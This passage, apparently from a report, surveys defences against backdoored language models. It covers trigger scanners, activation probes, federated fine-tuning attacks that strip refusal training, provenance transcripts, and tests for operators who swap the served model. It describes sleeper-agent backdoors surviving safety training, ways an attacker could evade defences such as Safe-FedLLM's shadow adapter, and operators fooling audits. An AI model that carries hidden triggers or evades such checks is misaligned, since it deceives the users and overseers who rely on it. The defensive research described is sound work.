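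Testers don't always need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the trigger is often enough. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

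A trigger made of ordinary text, like the file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment, is easier to find by accident. Developers can improve their chances of finding one by testing an agent on realistic copies of the systems where it will work, with the names and folders it would find there. They should also repeat each test, because the agent may behave normally in most attempts.

Retraining a model whenever testers find a problem can backfire. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work on sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger appears. In that work, standard safety training did not remove the models' backdoors, and training against misbehavior testers had provoked made the backdoors harder to detect.

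### Recovering the trigger from the weights

Someone who downloads a model should first scan the files for ordinary malware, because just loading an infected file can run an attacker's code, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). A malware scanner can't find a backdoor, though, because the backdoor consists only of weight values.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for backdoors. It takes advantage of the fact that models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they learned from:

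1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often repeats its training examples, including the trigger.
2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores how the model reacts.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious candidates. If one of them changes the model's answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

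The score in step 3 combines three signs. For a candidate *x*, it is the average over the questions *p* of

γ*A*(*x*, *p*) + δ*H*(*x*, *p*) + ζ*D*(*x*, *p*)

*A* measures how strongly the model connects the question to the candidate, *H* measures its uncertainty about what to write next, and *D* measures how likely it still is to give its usual answer. γ, δ and ζ weight the three measures. A trigger tends to make the model ignore the question, reduce its uncertainty and make its usual answer less likely, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

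The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would also raise none about one time in 18.

These rates apply to attacks similar to those in the experiment. The scanner can recover a trigger without knowing what the backdoor does, but step 4 needs a rule for recognizing a suspicious change. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one rule for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Someone looking for a different behavior would have to write another rule.

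Some backdoored models also don't repeat their training examples. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter under conditions that should have made the trigger easy to extract. The backdoor worked every time, but the trigger did not appear once in 586,120 characters of output, so the scanner would have had no trigger text to analyze. Bullwinkel and colleagues had detected backdoors in other adapters, so using an adapter does not by itself explain why the trigger never appeared.

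Triggers that depend on meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, are even harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity. Although they already knew what the backdoor made the model do, their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases about deployment for a model whose trigger was a deployment marker. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but a tester would have known from them where to look next.

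### Reading internal activity and comparing versions

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes reached an AUROC above 99% on models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. Given one random case with the backdoor active and one random ordinary case, the probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general examples that did not include the trigger.

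*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that backdoors were detected similarly well in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These backdoors made the models switch from English to French or German after a trigger. However, the internal features that revealed the trigger did not always control the behavior, so removing them might leave the backdoor working.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't normally have. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it for backdoors before release. Monitoring also requires a very low false positive rate. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

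A defender can measure how a model has changed by comparing saved versions of it, called checkpoints. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the size of the change to the weights could have exposed the dishonest coordinator. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for differences in internal activity instead.

Checkpoints are especially useful once someone has found a trigger, because the developer can use them to find when the backdoor entered the model. With 1,000 checkpoints, the developer can test the middle one, then the middle of the half in which the backdoor must have appeared, and so on. About ten tests will find the first affected checkpoint, provided the backdoor did not disappear in between. The developer can then examine the text or updates from that period. Anyone who had kept every round's model and updates from Covenant-72B could have done the same. In a federated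 project with secure aggregation, the hospitals could find the round but not the participant responsible.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Tests also have a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about an attacker who controls the whole training process in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

The first applies to testers who can only send inputs and read the answers. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester without the key can't find such an input in any realistic amount of time. This works for any classifier, assuming that nobody can forge the signatures, which much of the internet's security also depends on. A tester who can read the weights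 might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

The second result covers testers who have the complete model and all its training data. If the attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers at the start, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. The proof assumes that a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard to solve. It applies only to simple kinds of models, mainly one that learns from random wave-shaped features of its input, so it doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

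Both results assume an attacker who controls the training, such as a dishonest developer or coordinator, so they don't apply to someone who only plants text on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that checking the training process can help if someone other than the trainer supplies the random numbers, or if the trainer can prove that they are random. An organizer who wants outsiders to trust a model therefore has a reason to let several parties choose the random seeds together and to publish what others need to repeat the training.

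### When contributors undo safety training

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests. When several organizations later fine-tune the model together, a few of them can undo this training, so that the model complies with harmful requests even without a trigger. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) introduced this attack, in which hostile participants replace their training examples with harmful ones. A program can generate the harmful examples automatically, and the coordinator has difficulty telling hostile participants from honest ones by their updates.

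*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage with ten participants who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Honest participants used real conversations with chatbots, and hostile ones used a public collection of harmful exchanges. The researchers then sent the model harmful requests and judged the answers by two methods. The table gives the percentage of answers rated safe by each method.

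| Hostile participants and defense | Pattern-matching rule | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None of 10, plain average | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| 2 of 10, plain average | 60.8 | 20.8 |
| 3 of 10, plain average | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| 3 of 10, trimmed mean | 51.5 | 11.4 |
| 3 of 10, Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 20.6 |
| 3 of 10, Safe-FedLLM | 91.9 | 77.1 |
| 5 of 10, plain average | 45.8 | 7.7 |
| 5 of 10, Safe-FedLLM | 94.0 | 75.4 |

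With two hostile participants, the judge rated most of the answers unsafe. The two robust aggregation rules in the table barely helped. A test of general answer quality would not have revealed the problem, because the score rose slightly, from 2.72 without attackers to 3.18 with two or three.

The choice of harmless data also mattered. With conversations from another collection, the judge rated only 53.9% of answers safe even when every participant was honest. A project therefore needs to test for lost safety training even if it trusts all its members.

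Safe-FedLLM uses a probe that reads updates instead of internal activity. The results in the table come from its strongest version, which works as follows:

1. Before the project starts, the coordinator trains a simple classifier on updates that it knows to be harmless or harmful. The classifier looks only at changes in the first layer of the adapter.
2. During the project, each participant also trains a second "shadow" adapter. The shadow adapter never enters the shared model and serves only for testing.
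3. The classifier examines the shadow adapter after each training step and decides whether the change looks harmful.
4. If it flags a share ρ of the steps, the coordinator multiplies the participant's influence by (1 − ρ)<sup>7</sup>. A participant with three of ten steps flagged keeps about 8% of its normal influence.

The defense increased training time by 3%, from 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, but doubled the memory requirement to 41 gigabytes. Two simpler versions don't need a shadow adapter, but their classifiers become less accurate as the shared model changes, so these versions stop updating each participant's influence after 20 rounds.

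Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may not work for a different base model and that all participants must start from the same random values. They trained it on different examples from the same collections of harmful material that the attackers later used, so new kinds of harmful data could be harder to detect.

The shadow adapter may be a greater weakness, because it comes from the participant and is separate from the adapter that goes into the model. An attacker who knows the method could train the shadow adapter on harmless examples and the real one on harmful ones. To rule this out, the coordinator would need proof that both adapters came from the same data. The coordinator also has to read each participant's results, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

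Ye and colleagues' remedy avoids both problems. After the joint training, the coordinator uses a language model to generate examples of safe behavior and fine-tunes the shared model on them. The coordinator doesn't have to identify the attackers or look at individual updates, but the participants have to trust it with this last stage, as Covenant-72B's contributors had to trust Covenant AI.

Repairing the model at the end of training works best when testers can see the loss of safety. They can send harmful requests, count the refusals and keep repairing the model until it passes, but they can't do this for a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. Further safety training did not remove the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted from a single pipeline stage.

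### Peers who test one another

Some projects have no coordinator to do the testing. FLock, a blockchain-based system, uses validators instead. Each validator must put down a deposit, and its scores count in proportion to that deposit. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which eight participants fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model. Under plain averaging, one hostile participant planted a backdoor that, within 40 rounds, worked almost 90% of the time. With the validators, the backdoor's success rate stayed near zero.

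The experiment shows that a backdoor can spread through joint fine-tuning even in a large model. It is weaker evidence that the defense works, because some of the researchers are employed by the company behind FLock, and because FLock's validators, like Covenant-72B's, could miss a backdoor if they scored only ordinary performance.

Biswas and colleagues explain their testing procedure in much more detail. Their system, CHORUS, is for groups in which each participant averages its adapter with those of a few neighbors. A backdoor can spread through such a network from one honest participant to the next. In the main experiment, 16 participants had three neighbors each, and one attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a certain word. The attack had little apparent effect for about twelve rounds. By round 24, the last, the worst-affected honest participant's model refused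 78% of requests containing the word, although that participant had never trained on a poisoned example.

CHORUS tests adapters by their behavior and does not need to know the trigger:

1. The receiver of an adapter chooses an unusual word of its own. It shows the model three sample questions with answers, one of which contains the word and receives a refusal. Then it asks another question with the same word. A backdoored model copies the refusal more readily than a clean one.
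2. The receiver repeats this with 30 prompts and notes how often the model refuses. Everyone who received the same adapter shares this number. If a majority measured more than 25%, all of them reject the adapter.
3. In a second test, the sample answer is helpful. If the model refuses anyway, the refusal probably comes from its training, so the receivers collect the wording and compare what they found.
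4. Each receiver measures how much more likely the model becomes to write this wording after seeing it in the prompt. It then makes the same measurement with its own adapter.
5. A receiver rejects an adapter that fails either test. After repeated failures, it stops accepting adapters from that sender, apart from an occasional recheck.

Step 4 works because a model that has memorized a sentence is already very likely to write it, so an example in the prompt makes little difference. If Δ is the average increase in the log-probability per token of the wording *y*, the receiver calculates

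*r* = Δ<sub>sender</sub>(*y*) / Δ<sub>receiver</sub>(*y*)

and rejects the adapter if *r* is below 0.1. In one case, the example raised the log-probability by 1.07 for the receivers' adapters and lowered it by 0.08 for the attacker's, which gives a ratio of −0.07. Across the tests with 16 participants, attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024 and honest ones never fell below 0.110. The threshold separates the two groups, but the lowest honest ratio was close to it.

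The table shows results for two models and two sets of training data. The attack success rate is the average across the attacker's three neighbors.

| Model and data | Success without a defense | Success with CHORUS | Honest adapters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

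CHORUS rejected every hostile adapter in every round. No honest participant refused more than 10% of triggered requests in any round, which was also the limit when the researchers told everyone who the attacker was. An older method that compares the adapters' weights rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed 3% to 25% of the hostile ones.

Using both tests was important because each one alone missed 8% to 10% of hostile adapters. Biswas and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the first test and trained to evade it. By round 15, the attacker could pass that test, but the second test still caught the attack. They did not report trying an attacker who trained to evade both tests.

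CHORUS's main limitation is that it looks for refusals. A backdoor that leaks data or writes insecure code would produce no refusals for the first test to count or the second to collect. The group could design similar tests for other behaviors, but it would have to anticipate each one.

CHORUS also requires that most of each participant's neighbors be honest. A participant with three neighbors can tolerate only one attacker among them. The researchers tested up to three attackers but placed them so that no honest participant had more than one as a neighbor. If the three attackers had been placed at random in the 16-participant network, an average of about one honest participant would have had at least two attackers as neighbors. In a permissionless network, an attacker could try to surround a victim with many false identities.

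Testing with CHORUS made a run take three to four times as long, but added only 404 bytes of messages for an adapter of about 80 megabytes. A few hospitals sharing an adapter could probably accept the delay, since they do so to benefit from one another's data rather than to save computing time.

### Who is better placed to look

Inspectors can use only the tests for which they have the material. The table compares what different parties can examine.

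| Party | Weights | Training data | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized developer | All | All | All that it saved |
| Customer who uses the model through the developer's servers | None | None | None |
| Anyone who downloads an open model | Final model | Only if the developer published it | Only if the developer published them |
| Covenant-72B contributor | Every round's model | Assigned text | Models and updates from the rounds it followed |
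| Hospital in a federated project | Every round's model | Its own records | Models from the rounds it took part in |
| Pluralis-8B worker | One stage | None | That stage |

The centralized developer has the strongest position against someone who poisons web pages. Once its staff suspect a trigger, they can search the data for it, find out when the behavior appeared and check whether removing the documents containing the trigger prevents the behavior. A federated project can't search all its data for the trigger unless every hospital searches its own records.

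The developer still needs a reason to be suspicious, and outsiders who have the weights may find one first. They can run Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which needs only the model files. But many people running the same scanner will mostly miss the same backdoors, and an attacker can test a model against a public scanner before releasing it. Outside inspection therefore helps most when people use different methods and test the model on different kinds of work.

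If the developer or one of its employees is the suspect, the training data and logs do not help the public, because the developer controls them. Customers can then only test the model with prompts, which Goldwasser and colleagues' first result shows may achieve little. Open weights allow more thorough tests, and published data, random seeds and checkpoints would let others repeat parts of the training. A decentralized project could publish all of these more easily than a company that wants to protect commercial secrets. A group of hospitals could publish everything except the patient records, which an outsider would need to trace a poisoned example.

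## Establishing where a model came from and which model answered

Published data, seeds and checkpoints are useful to an inspector only if they really belong to the model under inspection. A clinic that downloads a model or pays for access to one may want to know four things:

- whether the files are the ones the developer released;
- what data and training steps produced them;
- who contributed;
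- whether this model, and not a cheaper or altered one, wrote the answers that the clinic receives.

Establishing where a model came from and establishing which model answered a request require separate evidence. Good documentation for one model doesn't help a customer whose requests go to a different one. A correctly signed file can also contain a backdoor.

### Matching a file to a release

A developer can identify a release by its hash. The weights of a model with 72 billion parameters fill about 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash from them. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Someone who gets the model from a third party can compute the hash and compare it with the developer's.

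An attacker who can replace a model file on a website can often replace the hash posted beside it. Developers can guard against this by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, provided they got that key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved that exact file. That person may have stolen the key, and the signature doesn't show how the model was trained.

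The signature should also cover the files that prepare the model's input, because changing those can change its answers. Rounding a model's weights to save memory changes their hash, even if the person who did it was honest. Users of the rounded copy need a signature for that version, or they have to repeat the rounding themselves.

A company can sign its own releases, but a shared project has to decide whose signature counts. Covenant-72B's contributors each computed the updated model after every training round, so several of them could have signed the same hash, as long as their machines rounded numbers identically. A thief would then have needed several keys to forge a release, though only Covenant AI could vouch for the fine-tuned version.

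### Training transcripts and forgeries

A training transcript contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, the random seeds, and checkpoints saved during training. An outsider can pick two consecutive checkpoints, repeat the training between them, and check whether the result matches the later one.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed using training transcripts as evidence that someone had trained a model. The proposal relied on forgery taking at least as much computation as honest training. Researchers soon found forgeries that took less, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) introduced forgeries that worked under different checking rules and took a fraction of the computation of the earlier ones. It concluded that nobody can design a provably robust check of this kind without a better theory of how training works.

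Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set themselves a harder task, which they call proof-of-training-data. Their forger can spend any feasible amount of computation and wants to hide which data the model learned from. They combine three checks:

1. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to generate the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one document changes both completely, so a forger can't pick a convenient starting point or invent data afterwards that lead to the finished model.
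2. The checker measures how well each checkpoint remembers the text that supposedly came just before it. Memorization of a passage is the model's average loss on text it has never seen, minus its loss on the passage. If these are 3.2 and 3.0, memorization is 0.2. On average, it peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text, and invented checkpoints don't show this peak.
3. The checker looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints and repeats the training there.

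In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, these checks detected a transcript that joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, even when a forger had filled the gap with invented checkpoints. When the checker sampled 1% of the text, the first two checks took 1.3% as much computation as training.

A forger is more likely to succeed by leaving data out of the transcript, since the checker can't test the model's memory of passages it doesn't know about. Repeating the training did expose one such omission, in which the researchers had secretly added 5% computer code to one of 18 segments, but the checker has to choose the right segment to repeat. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and therefore can't yet detect backdoors. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues' method also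 excludes reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the training data in advance.

*OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights, because the rule that turns gradients into weight changes can shrink the traces of tampering. In tests, an attacker who knew the checking rules got past proof-of-learning, proof-of-training-data and a third method in at least one setting each, but never past OVIG. OVIG added 14.3% to the computation. It needs a committee of checkers, most of whom must be honest, and doesn't keep the data private from them during a dispute, so hospitals could hardly use it for patient records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests limiting such exposure by having a data center that both sides trust receive the full transcript and rerun parts of it.

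Developers can also create the evidence during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that records every training step in a signed chain, with a hash of the data and a compressed sketch of the weights before and after. Altering an old entry breaks the chain, and the system replays random steps to check that they followed the declared procedure. An outsider with access to the data can then check whether the developer used a particular passage. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

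In the practical version of this system, the program that signs the record runs on the developer's own machine, with its code scrambled to make tampering difficult. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, change or imitate the program. This protection may be enough for a public leaderboard of research models, which is one of their aims, but a developer with a strong motive to cheat would have plenty of time to try to defeat it.

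Cryptographic proofs of the whole training run would avoid this assumption, but they take far too long even for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves how well the finished model predicts test passages. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the passages, then proves the result for those weights without revealing them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a passage of 512 tokens.

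The developer must commit to a model before seeing the test passages, or it could tailor the model to them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) found that most of the earlier protocols it examined either did not specify when the developer learns the test data or assumed the developer was honest. Even a sound certificate of this kind covers only the chosen passages and does not establish how the model was trained.

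### Records of who contributed

A shared project can publish a ledger of the contributions it used. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes one for training documents. Before training, the organizer publishes a hash of the document list and another of the starting weights. After each step or checkpoint, it adds the documents used, the test results and a hash of the new weights. Nobody can then change an old entry unnoticed. But the ledger doesn't establish that the organizer used the documents it entered, or that the training was done correctly.

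The record of Covenant-72B's training is unusually detailed. It includes the assigned data shards (portions of the dataset) and the shared updates. Lidin and colleagues also released checkpoints from during and after the run. Anyone with one checkpoint and all the updates accepted since then can recompute the next checkpoint without repeating any training.

Checking a single update is harder. To reproduce it exactly, an outsider needs the right shard, comparable hardware and two things that stayed on the contributor's machine: the optimizer's record of earlier steps and the buffer of changes that compression left out. Without those two, the outsider can only test whether the update improves the model's predictions on the assigned text. The record of updates also depends on people keeping them online, and it doesn't cover the final fine-tuning.

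Participants in a blockchain project usually appear as cryptographic keys, not names. If the same key signed two updates, someone with access to that key approved both. The signatures don't show who that was, whether the same person holds other keys, or whose computer did the work. Covenant-72B's 70 or more participants may therefore have been fewer than 70 people or organizations. With only a key, an organizer can withhold payment or ignore future updates, but can't find someone who is legally responsible.

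Hospitals in a federated project probably know one another by name, but they can't show which data produced an update. Seddik and colleagues note that such projects lack verifiable data provenance because the data never leave their owners. A hospital could publish a hash of its records before training and later prove to an auditor that it had not changed them. This wouldn't prove that the records were genuine or that the hospital had trained on them.

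A centralized developer can keep the most complete records, but outsiders normally see only the parts it publishes. They can't tell whether the developer later edited its records unless it published hashes of them during training.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A buyer can test a claim about a model's ancestry even without a transcript. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that relies on fine-tuning usually changing a model only a little. The tester gives many random prompts to the suspect model and its claimed parent, counts how often their outputs match, and repeats this with unrelated models as controls.

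If a suspect model chooses the same next token as its claimed parent for 620 of 1,000 prompts, and agrees with the most similar control model for 480, the two are probably related, because chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. If the suspect agreed with the claimed parent for only 490, the test would be inconclusive. The controls need to be of similar quality and serve similar purposes, since a good model may agree more with another good model than with a poor one.

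A model can also have several ancestors, for example when someone fine-tunes another person's fine-tuned model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tests many candidates together. Its benchmark contains 455 models with up to three generations of ancestors, but none has more than 3 billion parameters.

These tests can't show how a descendant model was changed from its parent. A backdoored copy may match the original's outputs about as often as a clean copy does.

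### How an operator can swap the model

A customer who uses a model through an endpoint (an internet address that accepts requests) can't hash the model's weights. The customer names a model and gets text back. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how inference providers, resellers and services that route requests among many providers now stand between the developer and the final application. Any of them could save money by sending the request to a cheaper model.

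*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to do this. The operator can use a smaller model, a quantized version (one with weights rounded to fewer bits), or a model from another family. It can swap the model for only some requests, or recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that an operator could also change the hidden instructions, shorten the model's hidden reasoning, or reuse an answer to a similar question.

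Customers have good reason to check which model answered. *One Token Is Enough* cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers that did not fit the original weights. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Of 24 endpoints from three of the services, 11 failed an identity test. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through the three resellers.

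A failed test doesn't prove fraud, though. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as supporting evidence, not proof, of which model answered. Faulty software can also change answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English requests got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

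### Tests that need only the text

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes between audits that a customer can run alone and checks that need the operator's cooperation. Customers can test the returned text, but simple tests are easy to defeat. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals from their output, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name worked badly when the operator had instructed it to give a different one. A statistical comparison of answers did no better than chance when the operator substituted another model on only 20% of requests.

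*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, introduces a stronger test for models with open weights. It takes into account that honest operators choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Send 200 different prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Run the claimed model locally and measure how surprising it finds each answer. For token *t*, let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H<sub>t</sub>* the surprise the model would expect on average and σ<sub>*t*</sub>² its variance. The answer's score is *z* = Σ(*s<sub>t</sub>* − *H<sub>t</sub>*) / √(Σσ<sub>*t*</sub>²).
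3. Choose the temperature that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of the operator's settings, which shift all the answers together.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are more than the claimed model produces under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

Suppose an answer has a total surprise of 78, while the expected total for the model is 60 with a standard deviation of 5. The answer's score is 3.6, so it counts as suspicious. The table shows how often the test detected an operator who swapped the model for 10% of requests.

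| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, operator's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from a third party | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
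| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test almost always detected a model from another family but could miss the previous release of the same model. In the case with 0% detection, doubling the number of requests didn't help, and swapping a quarter of the answers raised detection to only 7%.

An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU, not counting the work of setting the alarm threshold. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. A customer who audited the endpoint with the highest rate every month would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it makes sense to repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

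### Fingerprints of internal activity

An operator who cooperates can supply much better evidence. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside a model:

1. After every 32 tokens, the operator's software finds the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. It uses the largest because rounding differences between machines affect them least.
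2. It encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial, a formula that returns the right value for each position. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the values of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.
3. A checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the largest values. It can process the whole text at once, which is much faster than writing it token by token.

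In Ong and colleagues' experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues later reported that it misses small changes such as quantization because it uses a single threshold for all models. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a detection rate of 82.59% for Ong's method, compared with 96.02% for the newer method it proposes.

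TOPLOC has already worked in practice during the training of the reasoning model *INTELLECT-2* (2025), when untrusted machines wrote the answers that the model learned from. Validators could check a batch up to 100 times faster than a machine could produce it, and random checks with penalties discouraged cheating.

A fingerprint shows that the text and the internal values fit together, not that the model wrote the text. An operator could generate an answer with another model, run the correct one over it once and send a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that having to run the correct model removes the financial incentive to cheat. They also say that reading a text is typically three to five times faster than writing it, so some savings might remain. Losing the savings wouldn't deter an operator who wants to plant false information.

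Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words too. A model gives each possible token a score, and the software adds random noise and picks the highest total. If customer and operator agree on the random seed, the customer can reproduce the noise and calculate

δ = (*l<sub>c</sub>* + *Tg<sub>c</sub>*) − (*l<sub>o</sub>* + *Tg<sub>o</sub>*)

Here *c* is the token that the customer's copy picks, *o* is the token that the operator returned, *l* is the model's score, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. If *c* and *o* are the same token, δ is zero. A δ of 0.01 probably comes from rounding, while many large values suggest that another model answered or that the text was altered.

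More than 98% of tokens matched between honest machines. Token-DiFR could detect models quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly after 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mixture of honest hardware, its standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Token-DiFR adds no work for the operator. Sampling at temperature zero isn't random, so customers can already use it to check open models without agreeing on a seed.

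The operator also has to commit to any fingerprint before learning which answers the customer will check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out that an operator who produces fingerprints only on request could serve everyone a cheaper model and run the advertised model just for the checks.

### Why closed models are harder to check

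TOPLOC and Token-DiFR require the model's weights and the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions. As Song notes, customers of a closed model have neither. They can compare a reseller with the developer's endpoint, as Zhang and colleagues did, but have nothing to compare that endpoint with. In this respect, strangers running an open model on a decentralized network are easier to check than a large company running a closed one, although there are more of them.

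Attested hardware could help with both. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server that runs in a trusted execution environment, computes the hash of its loaded weights and includes that hash in its attestation. The server's source code is public, so customers can verify how it obtains the hash. An auditing program in similar hardware can test the same weights and certify the results, such as a score for resisting malicious instructions, so customers learn something about a closed model without seeing it.

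Cai and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an H100 GPU and found that switching on protection reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, throughput fell by about 15%. Customers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and make sure their connection ends inside the attested machine. Otherwise, an operator could present one machine's attestation and answer from another.

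Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a manufacturer, but they remain slow. In Song's system, the operator proves randomly chosen parts of the computation behind an answer. One proof for a model with 600 million parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. By default, the system tolerates an operator who skips just under half of the computation, but it would catch one who used a cheaper model for the whole answer. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the computation would take 6.6 times as many samples. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that even a valid proof doesn't guarantee that a large model did the work, because the secret weights may hide a much smaller one.

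### A buyer's check

Suppose a clinic buys a medical chat model. The seller says it fine-tuned the base version of Covenant-72B, and delivers the weights, a signed hash and a transcript of the fine-tuning. It also runs an endpoint for everyday use. The clinic hires a technician with access to suitable GPUs, who works through the evidence:

1. The hash matches and the signature is valid. The clinic has the files that the seller signed, but it doesn't yet know how the seller made them.
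2. A lineage test shows that the model agrees with Covenant-72B far more often than with unrelated models. The seller probably did start from it. The test leaves open what the seller changed.
3. The transcript has 20 segments, and the technician repeats two chosen at random. Both match. If the seller had tampered with five segments, the technician would have had a 45% chance of picking at least one of them, but with only one altered segment the chance would have been 10%. A few hundred poisoned documents could fit into one segment.
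4. Covenant AI's checkpoints and the stored updates, where they are still available, show how the accepted contributions produced the base model. They don't identify the people behind the keys or establish what each contributor did between updates.
5. The technician sends 200 ordinary prompts to the endpoint and scores the answers with the clinic's own copy. Nothing looks unusual, and answers at temperature zero fit the copy as well. The endpoint probably didn't send many requests to a very different model during the test. It may still use a close relative for some requests, or switch models next month.
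6. The endpoint provides an attestation with the same hash as in step 1, and the clinic's connection ends inside the attested machine. This links the delivered files to the answers, as long as the hardware is sound and the server's code doesn't let the operator add hidden instructions.

If the seller can't provide the attestation, the clinic can run the model on its own machines or rented ones, since it already has the weights. The clinic then controls which model answers, but any backdoor in the files will still be there.

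## Controlling misuse when the model is served

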